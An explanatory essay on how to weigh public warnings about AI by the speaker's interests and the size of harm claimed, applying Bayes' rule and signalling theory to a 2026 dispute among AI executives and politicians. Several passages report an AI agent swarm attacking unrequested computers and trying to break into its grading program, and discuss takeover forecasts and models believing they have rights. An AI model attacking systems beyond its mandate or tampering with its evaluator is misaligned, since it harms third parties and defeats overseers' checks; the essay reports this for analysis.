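# How to weigh warnings about AI by their source and by the size of the harm they claim

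## What is being judged when someone warns about AI?

A warning about artificial intelligence (AI) is a public statement that an AI system, or the development of AI in general, will or may cause harm. Engineers, company heads, ministers and academics issue warnings about anything from a flaw in one chatbot to human extinction. A reassurance is a public statement that a claimed harm is absent, small or unlikely. Most people who hear either one cannot inspect the systems in question, some of which are unreleased, so they go by who is speaking and how much harm the speaker claims. Philosophers use the term testimony for the general problem of when, and how far, to believe something because someone else said it.

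### The dispute of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He wrote on X that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that Anthropic and his previous employer, ChatGPT maker OpenAI, were gambling with people's lives. The post had over 150 million views within two days, according to Fortune (2026). Two colleagues who stayed at Anthropic backed him, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads research there on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, another research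 lead, wrote that more senior employees were generally more worried.

Four days later Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI had begun to speed up the building of the next AI, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) had attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack. The incident is named after one of the targets, the code-sharing site Hugging Face. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, agreed with him the same day, according to Khaleej Times' *Elon Musk, Sam Altman say they agree with Anthropic CEO* (2026).

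The reply came from Donald Trump and from Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, whose chips run much of the industry's AI. Scribner's (2026) *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call* reports that on 14 September Trump telephoned Huang, who was on stage at a conference, and told the audience that the whole thing was a hoax. Trump also said that the push for a slowdown helped people who did not want the industry to succeed, possibly including China. Later that week Huang put the chance of the world ending by 2030 at 0%. Hong's (2026) *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* takes its title from his remark about people who thought otherwise.

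These replies followed two rules of thumb. The first, "discount for interest", is to discount claims from an interested source, meaning a person or body that stands to gain or lose depending on whether it is believed. The second, "discount for surprise", is to discount claims that go far beyond what one expected. To discount a claim is to move one's belief towards it less than one would if it came from a fully trusted source.

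Discounting surprising claims and discounting sources with an interest can favour different people. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* describes Coxon's claim as sounding hyperbolic, but takes the concern more seriously after Amodei, who is more senior, voiced a similar but milder one. A discount for interest would have favoured Coxon. He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, as he told Axios for its *Scoop* (2026), whereas Amodei heads a company preparing to go public. Coxon still holds shares in OpenAI, though, so he is not free of interest either.

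Each side could also discount the other's claims because of its interests. Huang suspected the laboratories of ulterior motives, and then CBS News, in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*, asked him why Americans should trust a man with his incentives. Nvidia was worth $5.3 trillion, and its shares had fallen 3.4% on the first trading day after Amodei's essay. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia CEO takes call from Trump on stage* linked the drop to fears that a slowdown would cut spending. Huang answered that Nvidia has an interest in getting safety right because its success depends on the safe deployment of AI. Any AI laboratory could defend its warnings with the same argument.

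People who alleged a hidden motive behind the warnings also disagreed about what it was. Trump said the warnings helped China. Global Times, a newspaper backed by the Chinese state, wrote that the true purpose of Amodei's essay was to curb China's AI development (TimesLIVE, *Tech leaders and governments split over 'AI doom' fears*, 2026). Other sceptics thought the talk of danger would raise Anthropic's price before its share sale or let AI companies regulate themselves (Kobie, *Trump says AI concerns a "hoax"*, 2026). Amodei had anticipated some of this, saying in August that people suspect companies and governments of "cooking up some new way to screw them over" (Ma, *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, 2026).

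### Fact, forecast and request

A warning may contain a reported fact, a forecast and a request for action, and some of these depend more than others on trust in the speaker.

Some of the facts reported in warnings about AI are easier to check than others. Amodei reported that OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computers, sacrificed copies of themselves for the group and tried to break into the program that was grading them. Readers don't have to trust Amodei on this, because OpenAI disclosed the incident and METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated it and published the details on 26 August, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* Other reported facts are much harder to check from outside. Coxon wrote that executives soften their words in the press and express fear in private. Hubinger and Marks, who still work at the company, supported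 him on how frightened people there are. Their support counts for something because they risked annoying their employer, but they are insiders too, so it isn't an outside check.

Coxon's best-known sentence, which is easy to misread, reports that AI developers believe AI could kill everyone. Hubinger's reply ("Jacob is correct") confirmed that they believe this. Their belief is evidence that AI could kill everyone only to the extent that they are good judges of the question.

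Forecasts require more trust because nobody can check them when they are made, and even a sincere expert may be wrong. Raj (2026), in *I'm telling you, it's a hoax*, quoted Huang as calling whistleblowing "fine" but predictions about the future "less fine" because, in his view, they lack a scientific basis. Axios urged readers to take the insiders seriously but also called their warnings "impossible to validate or appraise". That seems too strong, at least for Amodei's forecast. He argued that a misaligned swarm has already existed, that such swarms are quickly becoming more capable, and that safeguards are not keeping up. A listener can challenge any of those steps without a theory about Amodei's motives. The weak point is the rate of progress inside the laboratories, because outsiders depend heavily on what the laboratories publish about it.

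It also matters which forecast is in dispute. The claimed magnitude of a warning is the size of the harm, or the probability of it, that the warning states or implies, and in September people who seemed to contradict one another were often talking about different magnitudes:

| Who | Claimed harm | Period | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | AI kills everyone | by the end of the decade | "could" |
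| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | the next decade | more than 10% |
| Amodei | agents take over the internet, perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | 6–12 months | "could" |
| Huang | the end of the world | by 2030 | 0% |

Huang's figure covers about four years and Hubinger's covers ten, so both men could be close to right if the danger lies mostly in the 2030s. Hubinger also wrote, in a passage NDTV quoted, that the risk from present models is low. He feared a superintelligence that emerges when AI improves itself.

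Requests need the least trust of the three, because a listener can ask what a measure would do and what its drawbacks are, whoever proposes it. People who rejected the forecast accepted some of the requests. Senator Mark Warner dismissed much of the doomsday talk but still wanted Congress to set AI safety standards by the end of the year, according to TimesLIVE. Huang, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0%, signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, alongside Amodei, Musk and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the accord calls on companies to monitor their models for dangerous capabilities, have an internal team test those controls, bring in an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge. These measures are close to the mildest part of what Amodei had asked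 for.

A warner's request can also show what the warner stands to gain. Huang told CBS News that the doomsday narrative might relieve somebody of existing laws. Amodei's plan has three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, limits on the pace of progress that companies in democratic countries agree among themselves, and coordination with authoritarian governments. The second step lends Huang's claim a little weight, because competitors who agree to limit their own progress may run into antitrust law, and Amodei wrote that some forms of agreement would need government support. However, Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Amodei reported in November that they had begun work (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026).

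### Who warns

The speakers in the dispute and the people they cited fall into five groups, which differ in what they can observe as well as in what they want.

- A developer on its own product. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, and in August Anthropic raised its own assessment of AI risk from "very low" to "low", as NDTV's *What Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Elon Musk Have Said* noted. Developers see the most, and they largely decide what everyone else sees.
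- A competitor. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, warned that Anthropic trains Claude on ideas about consciousness and welfare, and that a system which believes it has rights may be impossible to control. A competitor usually has technical skill and little access to the other company's work.
- A departing employee, such as Coxon, who has recent inside knowledge of one or two companies. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. His worry was about what the pressure to race would lead to.
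- A government on a foreign system. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could pose serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. Governments may hold intelligence that they cannot publish, which makes their warnings hard to check.
- An outside researcher, such as the staff of METR. Outsiders have less to gain, though Amodei's plan names METR as an example of the evaluators that companies should take in, so they do not have nothing to gain.

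A rival is an interested source that competes with the party it warns about or addresses. Rivals can be companies, states or political camps. Suleyman is a rival of Anthropic, and Chen speaks for a rival of the United States. Musk is also Amodei's rival, yet he endorsed the warning. Huang fits none of the five kinds neatly. His company, Nvidia, sells to the laboratories and loses sales if they slow down.

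### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is a theorem of probability that gives the change of belief a piece of evidence warrants. It is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so 1% is odds of 1 to 99 and 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The rule is then a single multiplication:

odds after the warning = odds before the warning × likelihood ratio

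The odds before the warning come from the listener's prior, which is the probability (or, for a quantity, the range of estimates) they hold before hearing it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the source is to issue this warning if the danger is real than if it is not.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 1% chance that AI will cause a global catastrophe within ten years. Then a researcher resigns and warns of one. The listener estimates that a researcher in that position has a 30% chance of doing this if the danger is real and a 10% chance if it is not. (These numbers are invented, and real listeners would struggle to supply them.) The likelihood ratio is 30 divided by 10, or 3, so the odds rise from 1:99 to 3:99, a probability of about 2.9%. The warning has nearly tripled the listener's estimate, but the listener still thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely.

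To reach Hubinger's 10%, the same listener's odds would have to rise to 11 to 99, which requires a likelihood ratio of 11. Someone who began at 5% would need a ratio of only about 2. Two people can therefore judge the source of the same warning in the same way and still reach very different probabilities.

The two discounts apply to different terms of the multiplication. Someone who discounts a warning because the source has an interest in it is claiming that the likelihood ratio is close to 1, since the source would have issued the warning whether or not the danger was real. If the ratio is exactly 1, the warning should not change the odds. Someone who discounts a warning because it is surprising may mean only that their prior is low, which the rule already accounts for. They may also mean that such a large claim makes the source less credible, which would lower the likelihood ratio too.

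Multiplying the ratios for several sources who agree is correct only if they formed their opinions independently. If Hubinger and Marks each added a further ratio of 3, the listener would multiply by 3 three times and arrive at odds of 27 to 99, about 21%. But the three worked at one company, and presumably saw many of the same results and talked to many of the same people, so the second and third opinions should count for less than the first. Much the same applies to Altman and Musk, who endorsed an essay that they had just read.

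Huang's prior of 0%, taken literally, is odds of 0, and 0 times any likelihood ratio is still 0, so nothing from Coxon, from METR or from a much worse incident next year could change it. Huang probably did not mean it that way. According to Scribner, he had also said that companies should pause or pace their work if they feel out of control. This suggests that he thinks the chance is too small to act on but not zero, in which case evidence can still change it.

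## How much should a warner's interests count against the warning?

An interest weakens a warning only to the extent that it makes the source more likely to warn when there is no danger, because that probability is the denominator of the likelihood ratio. Naming a motive for a warning, as Trump, Huang and Global Times did in September, doesn't settle whether the danger is real.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 possible dangers are real, so the prior for each is 10%. A well-informed neutral source warns about 80 of the real dangers and 90 of the other 900. Since 80 of its 170 warnings are right, someone who hears one should put the chance of danger at 47%. Now suppose the source gains from alarm. It still warns about 80 of the real dangers, but it also warns about 360 of the others, so only 80 of its 440 warnings are right, or 18%. The table adds two more sources and gives the probability of danger when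 each source stays silent. All the rates are invented.

| Source | Warns if the danger is real | Warns if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Probability after a warning | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 80% | 10% | 8 | 47% | 2.4% |
| Interested in alarm | 80% | 40% | 2 | 18% | 3.6% |
| Always warns | 100% | 100% | 1 | 10% | never silent |
| Speaks against its interest | 30% | 1% | 30 | 77% | 7.3% |

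If a source with an interest in alarm knows as much as a neutral one, its warnings are worth less only because it raises more false alarms. An interest that increases a source's warnings about real and unreal dangers by the same factor doesn't make each warning weaker evidence. Suppose a shy researcher would speak up about 40% of real dangers and 5% of unreal ones, and a book contract doubles both rates. The researcher is 8 times as likely to warn about a real danger as an unreal one, with or without the contract.

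Someone who wants to disregard Amodei's essay entirely because of his motives therefore has to claim that he would have been just as likely to publish it if AI agents were easy to control. That seems unlikely, given how much of the essay rests on the Hugging Face incident. More plausibly, his motives made him somewhat more likely to publish it even if agents were easy to control, which would lower the likelihood ratio but leave it above 1.

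Listeners rarely know which kind of source they face, and even moderate suspicion removes most of a warning's value as evidence. Suppose a listener thinks a source is equally likely to be neutral or to be one that always warns. The chance of a warning is then 90% if the danger is real and 55% if it is not, so a warning raises the listener's estimate of the probability of danger from 10% to about 15%. A warning from a source known to be neutral would raise it to 47%, and one from a source known to always warn would leave it at 10%. The increase to 15% is small because neutral sources seldom warn, so a warning makes it more likely that the source is one that always does.

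*Argument Content and Argument Source* (Hahn, Harris and Corner, 2009) gives the general form of this calculation. The listener works out how probable the report would be from a reliable source and from an unreliable one, then averages the two according to how likely the source is to be reliable. Hahn and colleagues call the result "just another likelihood ratio". The listener's trust in the source is the probability they assign to its report depending on the facts. If the source would otherwise warn regardless, trust limits how large the ratio can be. At 60% trust it can't exceed 2.5, even if a trustworthy version of the source would be infallible, so the warning can raise a 10% prior to at most 22%. At 90% trust, the warning can raise the same prior to at most 53%. A source that wants a doubtful audience to believe something improbable will usually do better by becoming more trusted than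 by adding to its claims.

People seem to roughly follow this logic. In one experiment by Hahn and colleagues, 97 sixth-form students read short dialogues in which someone argued, for example, that a drug was safe because one experiment, or fifty, had found no side effects. The speaker had read this either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email. Students thought the argument should be more convincing when the evidence was stronger and when the source was better, and the two together raised their ratings by more than the sum of their separate effects.

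### What is left after the discount

A listener who discounts a warning completely learns nothing from it about whether the danger is real and stays at the prior, 10% in the example. Even a complete discount doesn't justify calling the warnings a hoax, as Trump did. A warning is evidence of safety only if the source is more likely to warn when there is no danger than when there is. Hahn and colleagues mention such a source, a liar whose statements make the opposite more probable, but that liar would have to know the truth and reliably reverse it. A company that talks up danger to raise its share price has no reason to stop warning when the danger is real.

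A warner's interests might count against a warning in one case, where a company warns about a rival's harmless feature but keeps quiet about a serious flaw that its own product shares. This is plausible because AI companies build their models in broadly similar ways, but establishing it in a given case would take some evidence of shared flaws.

The same calculation applies to silence and reassurance. If the neutral source stays silent, the probability of danger falls from 10% to 2.4%, because that source would probably have spoken if there were danger. Silence from the source with something to lose by speaking lowers it only to 7.3%. Reassurance from someone who would probably give it whether or not AI is safe also does little. If the head of a company that sells chips to AI laboratories would call AI safe 95% of the time when it is and 85% of the time when it is not, his reassurance should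 lower a listener's estimate of the probability of danger from 10% to 9%.

*Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status and raise investment?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contrasts two of Sam Altman's public statements. In 2015 he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. When he addressed Congress in 2023, he listed concerns such as privacy, disinformation and cybersecurity, but left that threat out. Altman may have changed his mind. But the head of an AI company has reasons not to tell legislators that his product might end the human race, so they could have learned very little from the omission.

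### Statements against interest

A statement against interest is a claim that would harm its maker's interests if people believed it. In the table, a source making such statements warns of only 30 of the 100 real dangers and 9 of the 900 other cases. Its warning raises the listener's probability that the danger is real to 77%, higher than a warning from the neutral source does.

Listeners can easily give a warner too much credit for making a personal sacrifice, though. The prospect of loss filters out people who don't believe what they say, but that alone cannot make a warning more reliable than the warner's own judgement. Suppose a researcher comes to believe in 80% of real dangers and 10% of the others, just like the neutral source, and half the time decides to speak despite the loss. The researcher then warns in 40% of dangerous cases and 5% of safe ones. The ratio is still 8, and the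 listener still ends at 47%. The warning would be stronger evidence only if the prospect of loss also kept the researcher quiet when the evidence was weak.

Coxon gave up Anthropic shares, which is good evidence that he means what he says. How far that should move anyone on whether AI could kill everyone depends on what made him speak. Someone who resigns over a particular test result looks like the source in the bottom row of the table. Someone who resigns over a general worry about the direction of the industry looks more like the sincere researcher, and Coxon seems closer to that, because his worry was the pressure to race. Listeners should also count what a warner gains, since a widely read resignation can bring new opportunities even if it ends a job.

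### Talk that nobody can check

The table treats each source's habits as fixed. In practice a source knows that listeners will discount what it says and may exaggerate to compensate, which gives listeners a reason to discount more. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out the outcome for what economists call cheap talk, meaning messages that are free to send and that the listener cannot check.

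Suppose a regulator wants to match the strictness of safety rules to the true danger, and the right strictness is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. A warner knows the right value but always wants the rules 0.1 stricter. Each side's loss is proportional to the square of the gap between the actual rules and the rules it wants. If the regulator took the warner's figure at face value, the warner would add 0.1 to the right value. A regulator who knew this would subtract 0.1, and the warner would then add more, so the regulator can't rely on an exact figure.

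A vaguer message can still be credible. Suppose the warner says "low" when the right value is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. The regulator then picks the middle of the range, 0.15 or 0.65. When the right value is exactly 0.3, the warner wants 0.4, which is equally far from both. Below 0.3 the warner prefers the regulator's response to "low", and above it the response to "high", so the warner has no reason to lie. If the warner wants rules only 0.05 stricter than the regulator does, three categories can be credible instead of two. If the gap is 0.25 or more, no message conveys any information. Crawford and Sobel proved that, for a wide class of preferences, communication takes the form of ranges, and more of it is possible when the two parties' interests are closer. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found and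 fixed errors in the proof that such equilibria exist, leaving the theorem intact.

For warnings about AI, this suggests paying attention to the broad category and putting little weight on the exact number. If the speaker wants stricter rules than the listener does, the listener learns less from whether the speaker says 10% or 20% than from whether the speaker warns or reassures.

Sobel's (2007) survey *Signaling Games* describes two ways even the broad category can fail to get through. First, if every kind of sender wants the same response, talk conveys nothing. All job applicants would claim to be highly able, so an employer learns nothing from the claim. A company that wants a competitor's model off the market whether or not it is dangerous is in the same position as the applicants. The second failure can happen without a conflict of interest. If listeners ignore every message, senders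 have no reason to match their messages to the facts, and then listeners are right to ignore them. Sobel calls this a babbling equilibrium. A public that dismisses all warnings about AI as hype could give warners less reason to be accurate, and so help turn the warnings into hype.

Real people are somewhat more honest than the theory assumes. Chung and Harbaugh found in an experiment that most subjects had a limited aversion to lying, and that decision makers partly discounted recommendations from a biased expert. They concluded that making the expert's incentives public can improve communication but need not produce unbiased advice. Companies also face legal and reputational risks if their public claims turn out false, so these claims fall between cheap talk and hard evidence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* models this intermediate case.

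Complexity may also shift the balance towards the expert. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the outcome is inefficient and favours the listener. *Cheap Talk in Complex Environments* (Aybas and Callander, 2024) identifies an equilibrium, in a setting with many possible actions and much that the listener doesn't know, where the expert gets exactly what they would have chosen alone. AI policy looks more like that setting than like choosing a single number between 0 and 1. If so, a government may be well advised to follow a laboratory's recommendations and still end up with the laboratory's preferred policy. That is a reason to take particular care over the request that comes with a warning.

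### Evidence that somebody can check

A conflict of interest does much less harm when a source can show its evidence. Suppose every AI company has run the same safety test, with scores from 1 (safest) to 10 (most dangerous), each equally likely. A company can withhold its score but cannot forge it, and wants the public to think its model is safe. If nobody published, the public would assume the average, 5.5, so companies with scores of 1 to 5 would gain by publishing. Once they do, the public assumes that a silent company has the average of 6 to 10, which is 8, so companies with a 6 or 7 publish too. By the same reasoning, companies with an 8 publish next, and then those with a 9. Only companies with a 10 stay silent, so the public can infer their score.

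Economists call this unravelling. Sobel traces it to work by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, and adds the example of a pianist who can prove that she plays at least as well as she just did, but not that she plays no better, because she may have played badly on purpose. Similarly, a demonstration can prove that a model can break into a computer, but not that it can't, since the testers may have missed something or the model may have performed below its ability. It is therefore easier to produce evidence for a warning that a model has a capability than for a reassurance that it doesn't.

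Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked whether listeners also need competing sources. One interested source may be enough if the listener is shrewd, knows which facts matter and knows what the source wants, because the listener can then draw conclusions from what the source leaves out. Competition doesn't generally make up for a lack of that knowledge or shrewdness. It can when the sources' interests are sufficiently opposed, since each then has a reason to publish what the other omits, or when the listener is trying to advance the sources' own welfare. In other settings the listener needs both competition and scepticism.

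Several of these conditions are doubtful for AI, starting with the assumption that the public knows what evidence a company holds. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* shows that unravelling breaks down when listeners are unsure about this. In the example above, suppose there is an even chance that any given company never ran the test. The process now stops partway, and companies with the four worst scores, 7 to 10, stay silent. The public cannot tell them from companies with no score, so it treats silence as a score of about 6.4. Outsiders are in a similar position with unreleased models, because they often don't know which tests a laboratory has run.

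Disclosure also carries risks. Participants in a workshop reported in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) noted that organisations may have strong reasons to suppress what they know about a risk if they have no protection from legal or reputational consequences, and that very detailed disclosure could help people misuse AI. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) says that developers may likewise be reluctant to publish stress tests of AI systems they use in-house if the tests reveal weak safeguards. It recommends expanding arrangements like the one in which Anthropic gave METR existing internal documents and answered its questions. A company can therefore have good or bad reasons for staying silent, which makes its silence harder to interpret.

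Companies can also publish selectively. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (2026) points out that AI suppliers can highlight favourable benchmarks and under-report safety risks, even in the "model cards" that describe their systems. People tend not to be suspicious enough to treat every missing benchmark as a bad result. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a game in which some players could reveal or withhold private information. These players revealed good news and withheld bad news, and many of the others were not sceptical enough about what was missing unless they got repeated feedback.

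Unravelling also requires everyone to agree on which results are good, and for AI they don't. A test showing that a model is very good at finding software flaws would please a customer who wants to fix them but worry a bank that fears an attack. A company might publish such a result to promote the model, to warn people about it, or both.

Competition between AI companies probably helps more with warnings about one company's model than with warnings about AI as a whole. OpenAI and Anthropic have opposed interests about whose model is safer, so each has reason to publish the other's faults. Their interests are much closer on whether the technology is too dangerous to sell, and the critics most opposed to them on that question mostly lack access to the evidence. Adding sources can also leave the listener worse off, as Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) found in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications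 to Communication Games*. When publishing checkable information is burdensome, each source may publish less because it expects others to publish.

### Arguments and testimony

Logic textbooks call rejecting a claim because of the speaker's motives a circumstantial ad hominem. Lander University's *Introduction to Logic* defines this fallacy as treating a belief as mistaken or unproven because its holder's circumstances probably bias their judgement. *Why There Is No Argumentum Ad Hominem Fallacy* (2006) notes that textbooks typically call such attacks irrelevant to the merits of the position. They can't always be irrelevant, since the same warning leaves a listener 47% confident when it comes from one source and 18% confident when it comes from another.

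Whether the attack is sound depends on whether the speaker offers testimony, which the listener can only accept on the speaker's word, or an argument, whose reasons the listener can examine. The essay *Argument Screens Off Authority* illustrates the difference with two pairs of speakers. In the first pair, a famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old delinquent each flatly assert something surprising about rocks. The listener, Arthur, reasonably assigns a probability of 90% to the geologist's claim and 10% to the boy's. In the second pair, both speakers explain their surprising claims about physics, one with detailed arguments and references and the other with several leaps of faith, so Arthur can judge the explanations themselves.

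To "screen off" is a term from probability. It means that once the listener has fully taken in the argument, knowing who made it changes nothing:

P(claim | argument and speaker) = P(claim | argument)

Attacking a warner's motives is a fallacy when we can examine their argument, but it is sound when they ask us to trust them, to the extent that their motives would make them likely to give the warning even if it were false. Many warnings contain both argument and testimony. In Amodei's essay, the reasoning about swarms is an argument, while the account of the rate of progress inside his own company is largely testimony, which a reader may fairly discount.

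The equation holds exactly only for a listener who can assess the whole argument, including what it leaves out. A speaker with a stake in the conclusion can give ten good reasons and omit an eleventh that points the other way. So the speaker's motive is still useful as a hint about which omissions to look for, but it is no reason to reject the ten. People's instincts here appear to be reasonable. Harris, Hsu and Madsen (2012), in *Because Hitler did it!*, ran three experiments on the argument that a policy is bad because Hitler favoured it, and found that people's ratings responded to the factors that matter in a Bayesian analysis.

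### Are motives irrelevant to how machines will behave?

The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* takes the textbook position on whether executives talk about risk to create hype or to seem responsible: "These questions don't bear on the facts about how smart machines would behave." Whether discussing danger is profitable doesn't determine whether the danger is real, so one has to study AI to find out.

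This is plainly correct as a statement about machines. It is also a mistake to go from "the heads of these labs are liars" to "there is no threat", because a worthless warning gives the listener no reason to change their earlier estimate of the threat. A reader who can follow the book's arguments about why AI systems would develop goals that nobody intended doesn't need to ask what its authors earn from it.

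The position is weaker as advice to people who cannot assess the arguments. A warner's motives don't change whether the warning is true, but they matter to anyone who has to rely on the warner's word. *Isn't this all just fear-mongering* concedes that motives can tell us "a little about how much to trust the CEOs", but they may matter more than that to someone who depends on what those CEOs report from inside their companies. The website also relies on motives. It stresses that researchers "with zero corporate incentives" gave warnings years before the companies existed, and it cites whistleblowers, a Nobel laureate and the late Pope. Their lack of a corporate stake supports the warning only if a corporate stake would have weakened it.

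A warner's lack of financial interest helps less than the list implies, because a source with nothing to gain may also have no way of knowing whether the danger is real. A disinterested person who would warn in 40% of dangerous cases and 40% of safe ones has a likelihood ratio of 1, the same as the source that always warns. The website quotes Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, as saying in 2023 that the chance of AI killing everyone was "Maybe, like, 15 percent". Khan had no AI company to promote, but her job was competition and consumer protection, and her figure probably reflected what she had heard from people closer to the technology, some of whom did have AI companies to promote.

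## Do AI companies gain by warning about their own products?

A company's warning about its own product would normally deserve extra weight, because it goes against the company's interest. Many critics think AI companies are an exception because they benefit from talk of danger. If the critics are right, these warnings are weaker evidence than they seem. But the critics disagree about how the companies benefit, and their explanations would lead us to expect different behaviour from the companies.

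### Advertising, regulatory capture and distraction

The best-known accusation is that the warnings are advertisements. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could cause extinction. Buyers can infer that such a technology will handle everyday tasks such as email. Serazio, a professor of communication, calls the warnings part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not".

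Gary Marcus, an academic and prominent critic of AI hype, said that talk of a slowdown at OpenAI and Anthropic looked like "pre-IPO marketing", according to The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers*. Both companies announced in June 2026 that they had filed for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. Marcus differed slightly from Serazio in thinking that the aim was to address a public backlash against AI. A company trying to calm the public would emphasize brakes and safeguards rather than the model capabilities it would emphasize to look powerful.

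In October 2025 David Sacks, a technology entrepreneur who was the White House's AI czar until March 2026, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). Regulatory capture means turning regulation to the advantage of the companies it should restrain. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who long worked at Meta, and Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and AI educator, have argued along similar lines. In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, Ng wrote that companies training large models had pushed governments to burden their competitors, including those that publish their models for anyone to download. He also listed investor interest, attention and the chance to play saviour as motives for warning about AI.

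Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) explains how rules could help a company that has to obey them. An audit is a fixed cost. An audit costing $5 million a year (an invented figure) would take 0.05% of the revenue of a company with $10 billion in sales, but half the revenue of a start-up with $10 million in sales.

Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, says the real danger is in present job losses, surveillance and concentrations of power, not in the distant threats AI companies keep raising. In that remark, she doesn't accuse anyone of deliberately diverting attention. The Obsolete Newsletter, which covers the politics and economics of AI, describes a stronger claim, that Big Tech promotes the extinction story to distract people from the harm it is already doing.

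| Alleged motive | Who has to be convinced | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | customers and investors | warnings about how capable the product is, timed for launches and fundraising, whether or not any law follows |
| Regulatory capture | lawmakers | warnings that come with a request for rules, where the rules cost smaller competitors more than the warner |
| Distraction | the public and the press | warnings about remote harms, silence about present ones, and less public concern about present ones as a result |

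### Distraction

The claim that warnings about catastrophe distract people from AI's present harms has the weakest support. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the US and Britain. They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present harms or promoted its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more afraid of catastrophe but did not reduce their worry about problems such as biased decisions and lost jobs, which still worried them more.

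A company trying to distract people from present harms would keep quiet about them. But Amodei has spoken loudly about job losses, which are on Whittaker's own list. In January 2026 he warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. In April, the columnist Parmy Olson observed in The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* that Altman and his peers had largely moved on from extinction to jobs and cybersecurity. Some of them returned to extinction in September, but this is still an odd record for people who want to distract the public from near-term harms.

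Hoes and Gilardi measured what people worry about, but a legislature with limited time might still neglect present harms while it debates extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation, whereas concern rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. A company that fears public anger might therefore prefer to discuss extinction, but this possible benefit is very weak evidence that any company chose the subject for that reason.

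### Regulatory capture

The capture account is stronger, because the companies do ask for rules. On 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, published an essay that called for mandatory national safety regulation and endorsed four California bills. Its last section was headed "Use the window", according to Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*, a commentary that presents the episode as an attempt at capture.

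According to Townhall, the best evidence for Sacks's case is in Amodei's essay of the same week. Amodei asked for transparency, third-party audits and government help with antitrust law, but he did not mention product liability, the duty to pay for harm that a product does. Liability would grow with Anthropic's sales, while the cost of an audit would not. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks also prefers liability, but because he thinks it and market pressure already discipline the companies.

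The omission fits regulatory capture only somewhat better than it fits sincerity. Liability compensates victims after the harm, which is little use if the harm is extinction, so someone who really feared extinction would also want checks beforehand.

Sacks told the companies that if they feared superintelligence, they could agree not to build it, without an antitrust waiver. This is a weak test of sincerity, at least for Anthropic, which had proposed in June to suspend frontier development only if no competitor used the pause to get ahead. A company looking for an advantage would insist on that condition, and so would a company that believed its competitors were less careful. The condition is therefore almost no evidence of which kind of company Anthropic is.

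Some of the companies' behaviour is evidence against regulatory capture. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, which The Obsolete Newsletter calls the first real attempt at binding AI safety rules in the US. They may have objected only to that bill, but the simplest explanation is that in 2024 they wanted no binding rules at all. Anthropic has also let in outside evaluators without waiting for a law that would force its rivals to do the same. It would have had less reason to volunteer if it wanted audits mainly as a burden on others.

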